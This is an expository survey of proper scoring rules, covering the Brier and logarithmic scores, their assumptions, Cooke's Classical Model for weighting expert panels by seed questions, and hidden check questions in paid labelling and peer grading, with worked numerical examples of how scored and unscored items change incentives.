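# Proper scoring rules when the predictor can identify or influence what gets scored

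## What proper scoring rules guarantee and what they assume

A scoring rule is a formula for grading probability forecasts. If a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain tomorrow, the formula calculates a score from that probability and whether it rains. Meteorologists developed such formulas to check their own forecasts, and economists adopted them as a way to pay people to state what they believe. Forecasting websites use them to rank their members. Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score, and Metaculus uses the logarithmic score (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025, *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*). Language models are usually trained with cross-entropy loss, which is the logarithmic score with the sign reversed (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023, *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*).

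A scoring rule is *proper* if a forecaster gets its best score, on average, by reporting exactly what it believes. This guarantee can fail when the forecaster can tell which of its reports will be scored, or when it can affect the event it is forecasting.

Proper scoring rules came out of weather forecasting. In 1950 the meteorologist Glenn Brier looked for a score that a forecaster could not improve by being dishonest. John McCarthy first stated this property clearly in 1956. In a letter to the economist Martin Shubik, McCarthy (1981) recalled that the problem was how to pay a weatherman, based on the probabilities he gave and the weather that followed, so that he would reveal his actual subjective probabilities.

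### Definitions and an example

Take a question with two possible outcomes. Write y = 1 if the event happens and y = 0 if it does not, p for the probability the forecaster believes, r for the probability it reports, and S(r, y) for the score. Before the outcome is known, the forecaster can only work with the expected score, the average of the two possible scores weighted by its own belief:

S(r, p) = p · S(r, 1) + (1 − p) · S(r, 0)

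*Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005), the technical report behind their standard 2007 journal article, defines proper and strictly proper scoring rules. If S(r, p) is the expected score of report r under belief p, a rule is proper when S(p, p) ≥ S(r, p) for every p and r, so no false report has a higher expected score than the honest one. It is strictly proper when the honest report has a higher expected score than every other report.

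Two strictly proper rules are the most common in practice. The Brier score is minus the squared error, −(r − y)², and runs from −1 to 0. (Brier's original version sums the squared errors for both outcomes, which doubles the penalty but doesn't change the incentives.) The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability reported for the outcome that occurred, which is ln r if the event happens and ln(1 − r) if it does not.

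Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of rain is 0.7. The table compares four reports it might make.

| Report | Brier score if wet | Brier score if dry | Expected Brier score | Expected logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.693 |
| 0.7 | −0.09 | −0.49 | −0.21 | −0.611 |
| 0.9 | −0.01 | −0.81 | −0.25 | −0.765 |
| 1.0 | 0 | −1 | −0.30 | minus infinity |

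If a forecaster believes the chance of rain is 0.7, reporting 0.9 instead lowers their expected Brier score by 0.04, where higher scores are better. The exaggerated report scores 0.08 more than the honest one if it rains and 0.32 less if it stays dry, so the expected gain is 0.7 × 0.08 = 0.056 and the expected loss is 0.3 × 0.32 = 0.096. Honest reporting is best for any belief p, because the slope of the expected score with respect to the report r is 2(p − r), which is positive when r is below p, negative when r is above p and zero only at r = p.

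Both rules give the same report the best expected score, but they penalize other reports differently. Under the Brier score, reports of 0.5 and 0.9 have the same expected score because each is 0.2 away from the forecaster's belief of 0.7. Under the logarithmic score, 0.9 is clearly worse, and the expected penalty grows without limit as a report approaches a certainty that the forecaster does not have.

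Many reasonable-looking scoring rules are not strictly proper. Suppose a rule pays the forecaster the probability it gave to the outcome that occurred. If the forecaster believes the chance of rain is 0.7 and reports r, its expected payment is 0.7r + 0.3(1 − r), or 0.3 + 0.4r. This is highest at r = 1, so the forecaster does best by reporting that rain is certain. Gneiting and Raftery discuss this linear score as an appealing but improper rule. A rule that pays 1 when the outcome the forecaster called more likely occurs, and 0 otherwise, is proper but not strictly proper. With the same belief, every report above 0.5 has an expected payment of 0.7, so the honest report is among the best options but has no advantage over the others.

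### Why convex functions generate proper rules

Leonard Savage showed in 1971 that, for questions with finitely many outcomes, proper scoring rules correspond to convex functions, whose graphs curve upward like a bowl. Gneiting and Raftery extended the result to almost any kind of forecast. Apart from a technical condition on infinite scores, a rule is proper exactly when it comes from a convex function, and strictly proper exactly when that function is strictly convex, meaning its graph has no straight stretches.

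The reason is easiest to see on a graph of expected score against the belief p. Each report r has two possible scores, S(r, 0) and S(r, 1), so its expected score is a straight line from S(r, 0) at p = 0 to S(r, 1) at p = 1. Choosing a report means choosing a line. Let G(p) be the best expected score available to a forecaster with belief p. The graph of G is the upper edge of all these lines, so it can only curve upward or stay straight. Under a proper rule, the line for report r must reach that edge at p = r, because a forecaster who believes r can do no better than report it.

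The construction also works in reverse. Start from any smooth convex function G and draw the tangent at each point r. Pay the forecaster the height of that tangent at the right-hand end of the graph if the event happens, and its height at the left-hand end if it does not:

S(r, 1) = G(r) + (1 − r) · G′(r)

S(r, 0) = G(r) − r · G′(r)

Here G′(r) is the slope of G at r. A convex curve never falls below its tangents, so a forecaster with belief p has an expected score of at most G(p), and reporting p achieves it. If the curve is strictly convex, each tangent touches it at only one point, so any other report has a strictly lower expected score.

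The Brier score comes from G(p) = −p(1 − p). The tangent to this curve at p = 0.9 has height −0.09 and slope 0.8. At p = 0.7, the tangent's height is −0.09 − 0.8 × 0.2 = −0.25, which is the expected score of the exaggerated report in the table. The curve's height at 0.7 is −0.21, so the exaggeration lowers the expected score by 0.04, the gap between the curve and the tangent.

Any strictly convex function gives a strictly proper rule, so the principal (the person or institution that asks for the forecast and sets the reward) has many rules to choose from. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) considers an expert who can flip a coin of unknown bias, at a cost per flip, before forecasting the next flip. Every strictly proper rule leads the expert to report its resulting belief accurately, but the number of times it flips the coin depends on the rule. Strict propriety therefore doesn't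 ensure that a forecaster's belief is well informed, since a forecaster who has done no research can still report its belief accurately.

McCarthy had already seen this second problem. He wanted the weatherman to carry out the experiments that the principal would choose if the principal faced the weatherman's costs. His solution amounted to selling the weatherman the principal's business, together with a fair side bet on the weather. This payment also gives the weatherman an incentive to report honestly, because the expected profit from the business's best action is a convex function of the probability of rain. Each action's expected profit is a straight line in that probability, and the profit from the best action is the upper edge of those lines.

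### Entropy and divergence

The expected Brier loss, which is the expected score with its sign reversed, splits into two parts:

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = p(1 − p) + (r − p)²

The first part is the *entropy*, the unpredictability of the outcome itself. The second is the *divergence*, the error of the report. In the example, the entropy is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, and reporting 0.9 adds a divergence of 0.2² = 0.04. Every proper rule splits this way. For the logarithmic score, the entropy is Shannon entropy from information theory, and the divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the distance between two distributions. With a belief of 0.7 and a report of 0.9, these are 0.611 and 0.154.

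Misreporting can only increase the divergence. The entropy does not depend on r, so it is fixed for a given question as long as the forecaster cannot influence the event, but it varies between questions. An honest forecaster expects a score of −0.25 on a fair coin, −0.21 on a 70% chance of rain and −0.0475 on an event with a probability of 0.95. A forecaster who believes 0.95 but reports 0.8 expects −0.07, which is a third of the honest rain forecaster's expected loss.

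For this reason, Gneiting and Raftery warn against comparing scores from different sets of questions, where differences in predictability get mixed up with differences in skill. Meteorologists often correct for this with a skill score, which compares a forecaster's average score with that of a reference forecast, such as the historical record for the date. Skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper, although Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that the Brier skill score is asymptotically proper, meaning that the gain from misreporting becomes negligible as independent forecasts accumulate.

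### The assumptions behind the guarantee

The forecaster must want only to maximize the expected score, which *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (2025) describes as an implicit assumption of classical scoring rules. Ordinary caution about money is enough to break this assumption. In *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents*, Liu and Saona (2026) give the example of an analyst who is paid 100 × [1 − (r − y)²] for forecasting whether a project will succeed, where r is the reported probability of success and y is 1 if the project succeeds and 0 if it fails. An analyst who believes the probability is 0.75 and reports it receives 93.75 if the project succeeds and 43.75 if it fails, an average of 81.25. Reporting 0.5 pays 75 either way, so an analyst who dislikes risk enough will report 0.5 instead. If the principal knows the analyst's attitude to risk, it can adjust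 the payments to make honest reporting the best choice again.

Contests break the same assumption in a different way. As *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (2021) observes, competitors for a single prize care about their chance of being selected. Their score matters only because it affects that chance. Suppose two forecasters both believe an event has a probability of 0.7, and the better Brier score on this one question wins the prize. If one reports 0.7, the other can report 0.71 and win whenever the event happens, which gives them a 70% chance of the prize by their own estimate.

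Even a small outside incentive can distort a forecast, because small misreports barely worsen the expected score. Under the Brier score, moving a report by 0.01 from the true belief p worsens the expected score by only 0.0001. Suppose the forecaster also gains k times the amount by which it raises its report, perhaps because someone else profits from high forecasts and shares the profit. Its best report is then p + k/2, capped at 1, so any positive k leads to some exaggeration when p is below 1. Multiplying the scores by ten makes the exaggeration ten times smaller but doesn't remove it. A strictly proper rule therefore makes exact honesty optimal only when the forecaster has no other incentive to shift its report, and approximate honesty optimal when that incentive is weak relative to the scoring stakes.

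The guarantee also assumes that the *scoring weight*, the factor by which a score is multiplied before it counts, does not vary with the report or the outcome. A weight of zero means that the report is not scored. Waghmare and Ziegel treat two rules as equivalent if one is a positive constant times the other, plus an amount that depends only on the outcome, since neither change affects which report is best. This equivalence does not extend to a varying multiplier. If the forecaster can influence the weight, even adding a constant to every score can change the incentives. Brier scores are never positive, so a forecaster would want them to count for as little as possible. Adding 1 to every score makes them never negative, and the same forecaster would then want them to count for as much as possible.

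Finally, the forecaster must have no influence on the event. Most of the literature leaves this assumption unstated, but McCarthy's 1956 paper states it. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) quotes McCarthy's assumption that "neither the forecaster nor the [principal] can influence the predicted event". The assumption is harmless for a weather forecaster, but much less so for a newspaper that forecasts a bank run (an example from Oesterheld and colleagues), because depositors read the forecast before deciding whether to withdraw their money.

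The last two assumptions fit into one formula. A forecaster whose scores carry a weight w chooses its report to maximise

U(r) = E[w · S(r, y)]

where E stands for the average over everything the forecaster is still unsure of when it reports: the outcome y and, often, the weight w. If the report affects neither of them, and the weight is statistically independent of the outcome, the formula reduces to the average weight times the ordinary expected score, E[w] · S(r, p). Honesty is then still the best policy, provided the average weight is above zero. The weight does not even have to be constant. A principal who scores one question in ten, drawn at random after the reports are in, cuts the expected stakes to a tenth and keeps the guarantee.

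The formula separates three ways in which the guarantee can fail. If the forecaster knows the weight in advance, honest reporting still maximises its expected score wherever the weight is positive, but where the weight is zero every report gets the same score, so the rule gives no incentive for honesty. If the weight depends on the outcome, the forecaster does best by shifting its report towards the outcomes with more weight; if the weight depends on the report, it does best by choosing a report that produces a more favourable weight. If the forecaster influences the outcome, p is no longer fixed and the forecaster can reduce the entropy. The highest-scoring report may then be one that makes the event more predictable, even if it misses the fixed point, which is the forecast that is accurate once its own effect on the outcome is counted.

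## Expert panels weighted by their answers to seed questions

Governments and research agencies often ask panels of experts about quantities that nobody can measure in time, such as how much melting ice sheets will raise sea levels or how far radioactive material would spread after a reactor accident. The experts disagree, and the analyst who combines their answers must decide how much weight to give each expert.

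In 1991 the mathematician Roger Cooke published the Classical Model, a method for combining experts' forecasts. Each expert answers *seed questions*, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon know, and *target questions*, which the principal wants answered but usually cannot score. The analyst scores the seed answers and uses the scores to weight each expert's target answers in the combined forecast.

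Only the seed answers count toward an expert's score, so even a strictly proper rule would give the expert no incentive to be honest about the targets. Cooke's rule is also only *asymptotically strictly proper*, meaning strictly proper in the limit as the number of scored questions grows, and a typical panel answers about ten of these.

### How answers become weights

*Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model* (Cooke, 2016) describes the standard version, in which an expert gives three numbers for each unknown quantity: a 5th percentile, a median and a 95th percentile. An expert who answers 30, 50 and 70 for some percentage is giving a 5% chance that the true value lies below 30 and a 45% chance that it lies between 30 and 50. The three numbers divide the possible values into four bins with probabilities p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05).

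The analyst counts how many of the N seed answers fell into each bin. If s₁ to s₄ are the observed shares, the test statistic is

T = 2N · Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)

The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the observed shares and the stated probabilities, which is zero when they match. If the answers fall into the bins independently and with the stated probabilities, T approximately follows a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom when N is large. The expert's *accuracy score* is the p-value, the probability that a draw from that distribution is at least as large as T.

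Suppose that one of ten seed answers falls below an expert's 5th percentile, four fall in each of the middle bins and one falls above the 95th percentile. Each outer bin contributes 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.05) = 0.069 to the sum, and each middle bin contributes 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.45) = −0.047. The total is 0.0444, so T = 20 × 0.0444 = 0.89 and the accuracy score is 0.83. Other counts give these scores:

| Answers in the four bins | T | Accuracy score |
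|---|---|---|
| 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| 0, 5, 5, 0 | 2.11 | 0.55 |
| 1, 6, 2, 1 | 2.98 | 0.39 |
| 2, 3, 3, 2 | 6.22 | 0.10 |
| 3, 2, 2, 3 | 15.01 | 0.002 |

Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, point out that the highest possible score with ten seeds is 0.83, because a perfect match would need half an answer in each outer bin. They warn against reading much into differences between good scores. In their example, two experts give the same estimates except that one gets four medians exactly right. That expert scores 0.39 and the other 0.83, because an answer equal to the median counts as falling in the bin below it.

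The *information score* measures how concentrated the expert's distributions are. For each question, the analyst takes a range that contains every expert's percentiles (and the true value, for a seed), usually extended by 10% at each end. If pᵢ is the probability the expert gives to bin i, and rᵢ is the bin's width as a fraction of that range, the score for the question is Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / rᵢ). The analyst averages this score over the seeds. On a range from 0 to 100, the answers 30, 50 and 70 score 0.55, and the narrower answers 40, 50 and 60 score 1.15.

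Finally, the analyst multiplies each expert's accuracy score by their information score. Experts whose accuracy score is below a cut-off α get zero weight. The analyst divides each remaining product by the sum of these products to get the expert's *pool weight*, then averages the experts' distributions using these weights. Accuracy affects the weights far more than information does, because information scores within a panel usually differ by a factor of less than three, while accuracy scores differ by several orders of magnitude.

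### Scoring averages instead of single answers

Cooke has argued since 1991 against the more obvious method of giving each seed answer a Brier or logarithmic score and adding up the scores. In one of his examples, which Cooke (2022) repeats in *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment*, an expert gives a probability of one half for heads on each of 100 coin tosses. The expert's total score is the same whether the coin lands heads 50 times or 100 times, although 100 heads would be overwhelming evidence against the stated probabilities.

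His other example has two weather forecasters, A and B. Each gives a probability of rain for 1,000 days, using each of the values 5%, 15%, 25% and so on up to 95% on 100 days. For A, it rains on exactly the stated share of days. For B, it never rains on the 500 days when B gives a probability below 50%, and it always rains on the other 500. B's probabilities poorly match the observed frequencies, but B gets a better average Brier score than A, −0.083 compared with −0.168.

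Whether this is a fault depends on what the principal wants. B separates wet days from dry days perfectly, so anyone with a record of past forecasts could turn B's reports into near-certainties. A principal without a long record to correct the stated probabilities has to take them at face value, and would have reason to prefer A. Cooke has this situation in mind.

His alternative is a *scoring rule for average probabilities*. Take n questions with the same set of possible outcomes, such as the four bins. The expert's belief about all n answers together implies an average probability for each outcome, which equals the share of answers the expert expects to have that outcome. The rule scores a single reported distribution p against the observed shares s, giving R(p, s). It is strictly proper if, for every belief, the expected score is highest only when p equals the expert's average probabilities.

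One such rule is the negative of the divergence used in T, which equals Σ sᵢ ln pᵢ − Σ sᵢ ln sᵢ. With fixed bins, the expert's report affects only the first term, which is the average logarithmic score. The expected value of that term depends on the expert's belief only through the average probabilities, so the rule is strictly proper for any number of questions, even if the expert thinks the answers depend on one another. However, the Classical Model needs a positive number to multiply by the information score, and it uses the p-value of T. Cooke's proof that this product is proper holds only in the limit.

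### What the limit theorem requires

Cooke's theorem has four conditions:

- The number of seeds grows without limit.
- The expert believes that the seed answers are independent and gives each of them the same bin probabilities.
- The cut-off is positive and does not depend on the answers.
- The information score, or whatever else multiplies the accuracy score, stays between two fixed positive bounds.

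The proof compares an honest expert with one who misreports. If the expert is honest, the distribution of T approaches chi-square as the number of seed questions grows, so the accuracy score becomes roughly uniform between 0 and 1. If scores below the cut-off α count as zero, the expected score approaches (1 − α²)/2, which is close to one half when α is small.

Now suppose the expert misreports, so that by their own belief the answers will fall into the bins with some other probabilities q. By the law of large numbers, the observed shares settle near q. Their divergence from p settles near a positive number D, and T grows like 2ND. Sooner or later T passes any threshold, so the chance that the expert gets any weight goes to zero. The information score is bounded and cannot make up for this. (Cooke's formal version lets the expert choose probabilities for fixed bins, but the same argument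 works for an expert who moves the edges of the bins.)

The theorem guarantees only that honesty scores better than any particular misreport given enough seeds. A smaller misreport may need more seeds, so at any given number, a slight exaggeration may still score better than honesty. The theorem also concerns the expert's own score, while an expert who wants influence cares about their share of the total, which depends on their colleagues' scores too.

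The theory requires a positive cut-off but doesn't determine its level, as Cooke recalls in *Response to discussants* (2008). Simon French suggested choosing the level that gives the pooled forecast the best combined score on the seed questions, and this became the usual practice. It typically leaves only one or two experts with any weight. It also makes the cut-off depend on the answers, which the theorem as stated does not cover.

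Other practitioners, most notably Willy Aspinall, set the cut-off so low that every expert gets some weight. Cooke thought this did not quite fit the thinking behind scoring rules, although it had given good results in practice. In 2022 Cooke went further, writing that the rule is not strictly proper if the analyst decides to include everyone after seeing the results. The proof depends little on the cut-off, though, because a misreporting expert's p-value would shrink towards zero even without it.

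*Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data* (Nane and Cooke, 2024) compares pooled forecasts from 49 studies involving 526 experts. The median accuracy score was 0.55 with the optimised cut-off, 0.39 with no cut-off and 0.29 with equal weights. This comparison favours the optimised cut-off, because the analysts chose it using the same seed questions they scored it on. The pooled median was slightly closer to the true value with no cut-off, with a typical error of 65%, against 74% with the optimised cut-off and 84% with equal weights.

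### Honesty with ten seeds

With ten seeds, an expert can gain by exaggerating their confidence. Suppose the expert believes that each seed answer is normally distributed around 50, with a 90% chance of lying between 30 and 70. The range is 0 to 100, the answers are independent and there is no cut-off. The table shows the expected scores if the expert keeps the median at 50 but widens or narrows their stated 90% interval.

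| Reported interval | Expert's real belief that it contains the answer | Expected accuracy score | Information score | Expected product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28.0 to 72.0 | 93% | 0.448 | 0.47 | 0.211 |
| 30.0 to 70.0 (honest) | 90% | 0.442 | 0.55 | 0.243 |
| 32.1 to 67.9 | 86% | 0.417 | 0.64 | 0.268 |
| 33.7 to 66.3 | 82% | 0.380 | 0.72 | 0.275 |
| 34.4 to 65.6 | 80% | 0.358 | 0.76 | 0.273 |

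An expert who reports an interval that they believe has only an 82% chance of containing the answer expects a product about 13% higher than they would get by reporting honestly. A cut-off of 0.05 barely changes this. Even the accuracy score alone favours intervals slightly wider than the honest ones, because ten answers fit the stated probabilities imperfectly whatever the expert does.

Adding seeds increases the penalty for exaggeration. Reporting the 82% interval raises T by about 0.6 on average with ten seeds and by about 5.9 with a hundred, and a T above 7.8 means an accuracy score below 0.05. But Hanea and Nane say a hundred seeds is not feasible in practice. They argue for at least 15, while the original recommendation was eight to ten.

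Luck also affects experts' scores more when there are few seed questions. In *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model*, Cooke (2013) simulated an overconfident expert whose 90% intervals contain the answer only 60% of the time. This expert got a higher accuracy score than a perfectly calibrated one in 24% of cases with five seed questions and in 14% with ten.

In real panels, deliberate exaggeration is probably a smaller problem than overconfidence that experts don't notice in themselves. In the studies that Hanea and Nane examined, 73% of 322 experts had accuracy scores below 0.05, which the best strategy in the table would rarely produce.

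### A high score without knowledge

The accuracy score depends only on how many answers fall into each bin, so an expert can do well on it without knowing anything about the individual questions. The information score is partly meant to prevent this, but whether it does depends on the expert's strategy.

Suppose the true answers are percentages spread evenly between 0 and 100. An ignorant expert who answers 5, 50 and 95 to every question will, on average, have the right share of true answers in each bin. But the expert's bins are as wide as those of a uniform distribution, so their information score is zero, and so is their weight in the pool.

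Now take an expert who knows only that all ten answers lie between 3 and 97, and who decides in advance which bin each answer should fall into:

| Percentiles reported | Number of seeds | Where the answer falls | Information score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97, 98, 99 | 1 | Below the 5th percentile | 3.36 |
| 1, 98, 99 | 4 | Between the 5th percentile and the median | 1.53 |
| 1, 2, 99 | 4 | Between the median and the 95th percentile | 1.53 |
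| 1, 2, 3 | 1 | Above the 95th percentile | 3.36 |

The counts are certain to be 1, 4, 4 and 1, so the accuracy score is 0.83, the maximum. The information score is also high, averaging 1.89, because every answer puts at least 45% of the probability into an interval one point wide that cannot contain the true value. The product is 1.57, more than six times what the honest and better-informed expert in the previous example can expect. The information score would not look suspicious, since half of the 322 experts in Hanea and Nane's data scored above 1.47.

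Adding more seeds doesn't solve the problem. With 20 seeds, the same expert can arrange for 1, 9, 9 and 1 of the true values to fall in the four bins, which matches the stated probabilities exactly and earns an accuracy score of 1. This works for any multiple of 20 seeds, while an honest expert's expected accuracy score stays near one half. It doesn't contradict the limit theorem, which covers only experts who give every seed the same bin probabilities, because this expert is certain where each true value will fall. The accuracy score checks only whether the bins are right on average, so it doesn't detect that every report is dishonest. A proper score for each report would penalize 97, 98 and 99 when the true value is 40.

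In Cooke's original protocol, a facilitator interviews each expert in person, and a facilitator who read these answers would probably notice something odd. The protection then comes from the facilitator, not the scoring rule.

### Target answers that nobody will score

Even a perfect incentive on the seed questions would extend to the target questions only if experts could not tell the two apart. An expert who recognises a target question knows that their answer will not change their pool weight. If they want the study to reach a particular conclusion, they can answer the seeds honestly, earn a high weight and then shift their target answers. Cooke requires a proper scoring rule partly to discourage experts from tilting their assessments towards a desired outcome, but the rule discourages this only on questions that the analyst scores.

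One variant of the model gives experts an incentive to overstate their certainty on the target questions. With *item weights*, the analyst multiplies each expert's accuracy score by their information score on the particular question, which for a target question depends on the target answer itself. Cooke introduced item weights so that experts could reduce their own influence where they know less, but an expert can just as easily increase it by giving a narrower interval. Narrowing a target answer from 30, 50 and 70 to 40, 50 and 60 raises the information score from 0.55 to 1.14, which roughly doubles the expert's influence on that question before normalisation. The analyst has no true value to show that the interval was too narrow.

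How easily experts can recognise seed questions depends on where the questions come from. For Hanea and Nane, the best seeds are questions about the expert's own field whose answers will appear soon after the session, such as figures from an official report due the following month. These may not stand out from the targets. Analysts often have to use past data instead, such as figures from confidential reports, and Hanea and Nane expect experts to identify some of these as seeds. Some questionnaires mix seeds and targets in random order. Hanea and Nane mention experts' growing fatigue as an argument for this format, which should also make the targets harder to pick out. Paid labelling services likewise hide check questions among ordinary tasks.

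### Clemen's criticism and the validation studies

In 2008, the decision analyst Robert Clemen raised a more basic objection, that the Classical Model may pick out the experts who did best on the seeds without producing better forecasts on anything else. According to Cooke, Clemen took 14 studies, removed one seed at a time, calculated the weights from the remaining seeds and used them to forecast the removed seed. Performance weights beat equal weights in 9 of the 14 studies. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least that favourable to performance weights would occur by chance about 21% of the time.

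Cooke replied that removing seeds one at a time is biased against performance weights. He illustrated this with two experts who give probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 for heads, on a coin that has landed heads and tails equally often. Weighted by how well they fit the data, they count equally, and the pooled probability is 0.5. Removing one tail gives the first expert four times the weight of the second and raises the pooled probability of heads to 0.68, which is then used to forecast the removed tail. Removing a head shifts the forecast towards tails by the same amount. In the Classical Model too, removing a seed raises the weight of the experts who got that seed wrong.

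The bias is real, but the example doesn't show how much it affected Clemen's 14 studies. Cooke avoided it in a 2008 test of 13 studies with at least 16 seeds each. For each study, he calculated weights from half the seeds and tested them on the other half, then swapped the halves. Performance weights did better in 20 of the 26 comparisons, which has a probability of 0.0012 if each comparison is a fair coin toss. That probability is somewhat too low, because the same experts appear in both halves of each study.

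Other groups got mixed results. In 2008, Lin and Cheng found that performance weights did significantly better than equal weights across 28 studies, but in 2009 they found no significant difference across 40 studies. Cooke later complained that many of their figures did not match the original studies. The most extensive test that Cooke reviewed in 2013 was by Eggstaff, Mazzuchi and Sarkani, who used every possible split of the seed questions in 62 studies. Performance weights did better in 45 of the 62 studies, and on average their combined score was about 2.5 times that of equal weights.

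Colson and Cooke added 33 newer studies in 2017, and the collection has grown since. Cooke reports that the latest cross-validation, on 49 studies published after 2006, rejected the hypothesis of no difference with a p-value of 1.8 × 10⁻⁷. The results look even better when analysts test the pooled forecasts on the same seeds that produced the weights. In those tests, performance weights had the higher combined score in 53 of 58 studies. Nane and Cooke acknowledge that accuracy usually drops somewhat on new questions.

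The researchers also tested whether the experts really differed or some were just lucky. For each of the 58 studies, they shuffled the answers among the experts 1,000 times, so that each made-up expert had a random mixture of real answers. If the real differences were only noise, a real panel's average accuracy would be equally likely to rank anywhere among the shuffled results. The real panels ranked much too high for noise to be the whole explanation. Cooke estimates that the differences may be noise in a fifth to a quarter of the studies, depending on the measure.

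Together, these studies make it likely that performance weights beat equal weights on further questions of the same kind, at least by the model's own combined score. They do not test whether experts answer the target questions honestly, because the held-out questions were also seed questions. The experts answered them in a session where they knew that the analyst would score some of their answers. The studies would not detect an expert who answered the seed questions honestly but skewed their answers to the target questions.

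### Seeds that share a cause

The chi-square distribution applies only if the seed answers fall into the bins independently, but in practice the answers often share a cause. In one study of political violence, eight of the 21 seeds were the numbers of terrorist attacks in eight world regions in 2016. A global surge in attacks would have put most of these answers above the experts' medians. An expert with sensible uncertainty about each region would then look badly calibrated because of a single surprise.

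Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, used simulations to estimate how large this effect can be. Perfectly calibrated experts should have scored below 0.05 about 5% of the time. With strongly dependent seeds, they did so 14% of the time with 10 seeds, 57% with 50 and 68% with 100. More seeds made the problem worse because the formula counted each one as independent evidence, when most repeated information from the others.

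Calleo measures the loss by the effective number of seeds, which is how many independent seeds would carry the same information. If every pair of seeds has a correlation of at least 0.25 after allowing for what the expert knows, the seeds carry no more information than about 15 independent ones, however many there are. Then the observed shares do not settle near the stated probabilities even for an honest expert, and the proof of asymptotic strict properness no longer holds.

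Three studies had enough data on their seeds for Calleo to estimate the dependence. Their 21, 18 and 20 seeds were equivalent to about 11, 13 and 11 independent ones, although the estimates vary considerably with the assumptions, from 8 to 15 for the first study. He also recalculated the scores in 45 published studies. With the usual formula, 75% of 453 experts scored below 0.05. If the seeds were counted as half their number, the share would fall to 53%, and more than 5% of the total pool weight would move between experts in 44% of the studies.

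Correcting the scores did not improve the pooled forecasts in Calleo's simulations. With strong dependence and no cut-off, weighting by the usual scores reduced forecast error on new questions by 17% relative to equal weights, compared with 14% for the corrected scores. The usual scores penalize every expert too heavily, but the heaviest penalties fall mostly on experts who really are miscalibrated, so the excess does little damage and may even help.

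Dependence between seeds also weakens the evidence from cross-validation. If an analyst splits related seeds at random, both halves contain the same surprise, and an expert who happened to anticipate it will score well in both. Calleo recommends keeping related seeds in the same half, so that the held-out half is closer to a new set of questions.

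## Hidden check questions in paid labelling and peer grading

A company that pays people to label data could check any label it wanted to, whereas nobody can score an expert panel's target questions in time to use the answers. But an expert's answer costs more than an ordinary worker's, so the company checks only a few labels. Usually it prepares correct answers to a small set of items, mixes these *check questions* (the industry calls them gold questions) in with the ordinary items, and uses the results to decide who gets paid. *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control* (Checco, Bates and Demartini, 2020) describes how the labelling platform Figure Eight by default gave each worker a quiz of ten check questions, followed by pages of ten items with one check question on each. Workers had to get at least 70% of the check questions right.

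Peer grading works in a similar way. *Mechanical TA 2* (Zarkoob, Abdolhosseini and Leyton-Brown, 2021) describes a system in which students grade one another's assignments, and teaching assistants regrade a random selection and rate the students' reviews of them out of ten. Instructors can also mix in old assignments whose correct grades they know. A review of one of these starts with ten points and loses the square of each error, so a student scores 8 for being off by one on two questions and 6 for being off by two on one question.

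### The arithmetic of random checks

If the principal scores each item with probability q, independently of the report and the correct answer, the expected score is q · S(r, p). A strictly proper rule therefore stays strictly proper for any q > 0.

If each item is scored with probability q, the expected penalty for misreporting shrinks to q times the divergence between belief and report. Exaggerating from 0.7 to 0.9 adds 0.04 to the expected Brier score when every item is scored, but only 0.002 when the principal scores one item in twenty.

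This matters when the worker has another motive. Take a student who reports the probability that a classmate's essay deserves a pass, and who would like classmates to do well. If each unit of exaggeration is worth b to this student, the best report maximises

b · r − q(r − p)²

The slope is b − 2q(r − p), which is zero at r = p + b/(2q). The table shows the result for b = 0.01, assuming p is low enough to keep the report below 1.

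| Share of items scored (q) | Shift in the report | Squared error added |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.005 | 0.000025 |
| 20% | 0.025 | 0.000625 |
| 5% | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 1% | 0.5 | 0.25 |

Scoring one item in twenty instead of all of them makes the shift in reports 20 times as large and the added squared error 400 times as large. A motive to misreport that is too weak to notice under full scoring can therefore ruin the reports when checks are rare.

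The effort of reading has a similar effect. Suppose a worker who hasn't read an item gives it a probability of 0.5, and reading it would move that belief to either 0.9 or 0.1. Reading improves the expected Brier score from −0.25 to −0.09, a gain of 0.16. If the principal scores only 5% of items, the expected gain falls to 0.008, and a worker whose time is worth more than that will skip the reading and report 0.5, which is honest but useless to the principal.

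### When workers can tell which items count

The q in these formulas is the worker's own estimate, and it can differ from item to item. Suppose the principal checks 5% of items, but a clue tells the worker that about one item in ten has a 40% chance of being a check question and the rest have a 1% chance. With b = 0.01, the worker shifts reports by 0.0125 in the first group and by 0.5 in the second, an average of about 0.45. A worker without the clue would use 5% for every item and shift each report by 0.1.

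When a worker knows that an item is unscored, the scoring rule rewards every report on it equally. Any outside motive to misreport, however small, then makes some dishonest report strictly better than an honest one. If reading the item takes effort that the worker would rather avoid, the worker does better by not reading it.

Repetition can reveal which questions are checks. Correct answers are expensive to obtain, so the set of check questions is small and many workers get the same ones. Checco and colleagues consider a job with 2,000 ordinary items and 100 check questions, in which three workers label each ordinary item. By the time 50 workers have finished the quiz and one page each, the average check question has appeared 5.5 times, while no ordinary item appears more than three times. No worker sees the same check question twice, so workers can notice the repetition only by sharing what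 they have seen.

Checco and colleagues first described a tool for detecting hidden check questions in *All That Glitters Is Gold* (2018). A browser plug-in turns each item into a short fingerprint and sends it to a shared server. The server groups similar fingerprints, counts how often each group has appeared and estimates the probability that an item is a check question. Similar items have similar fingerprints, so changing a few words or numbers in a check question doesn't hide it.

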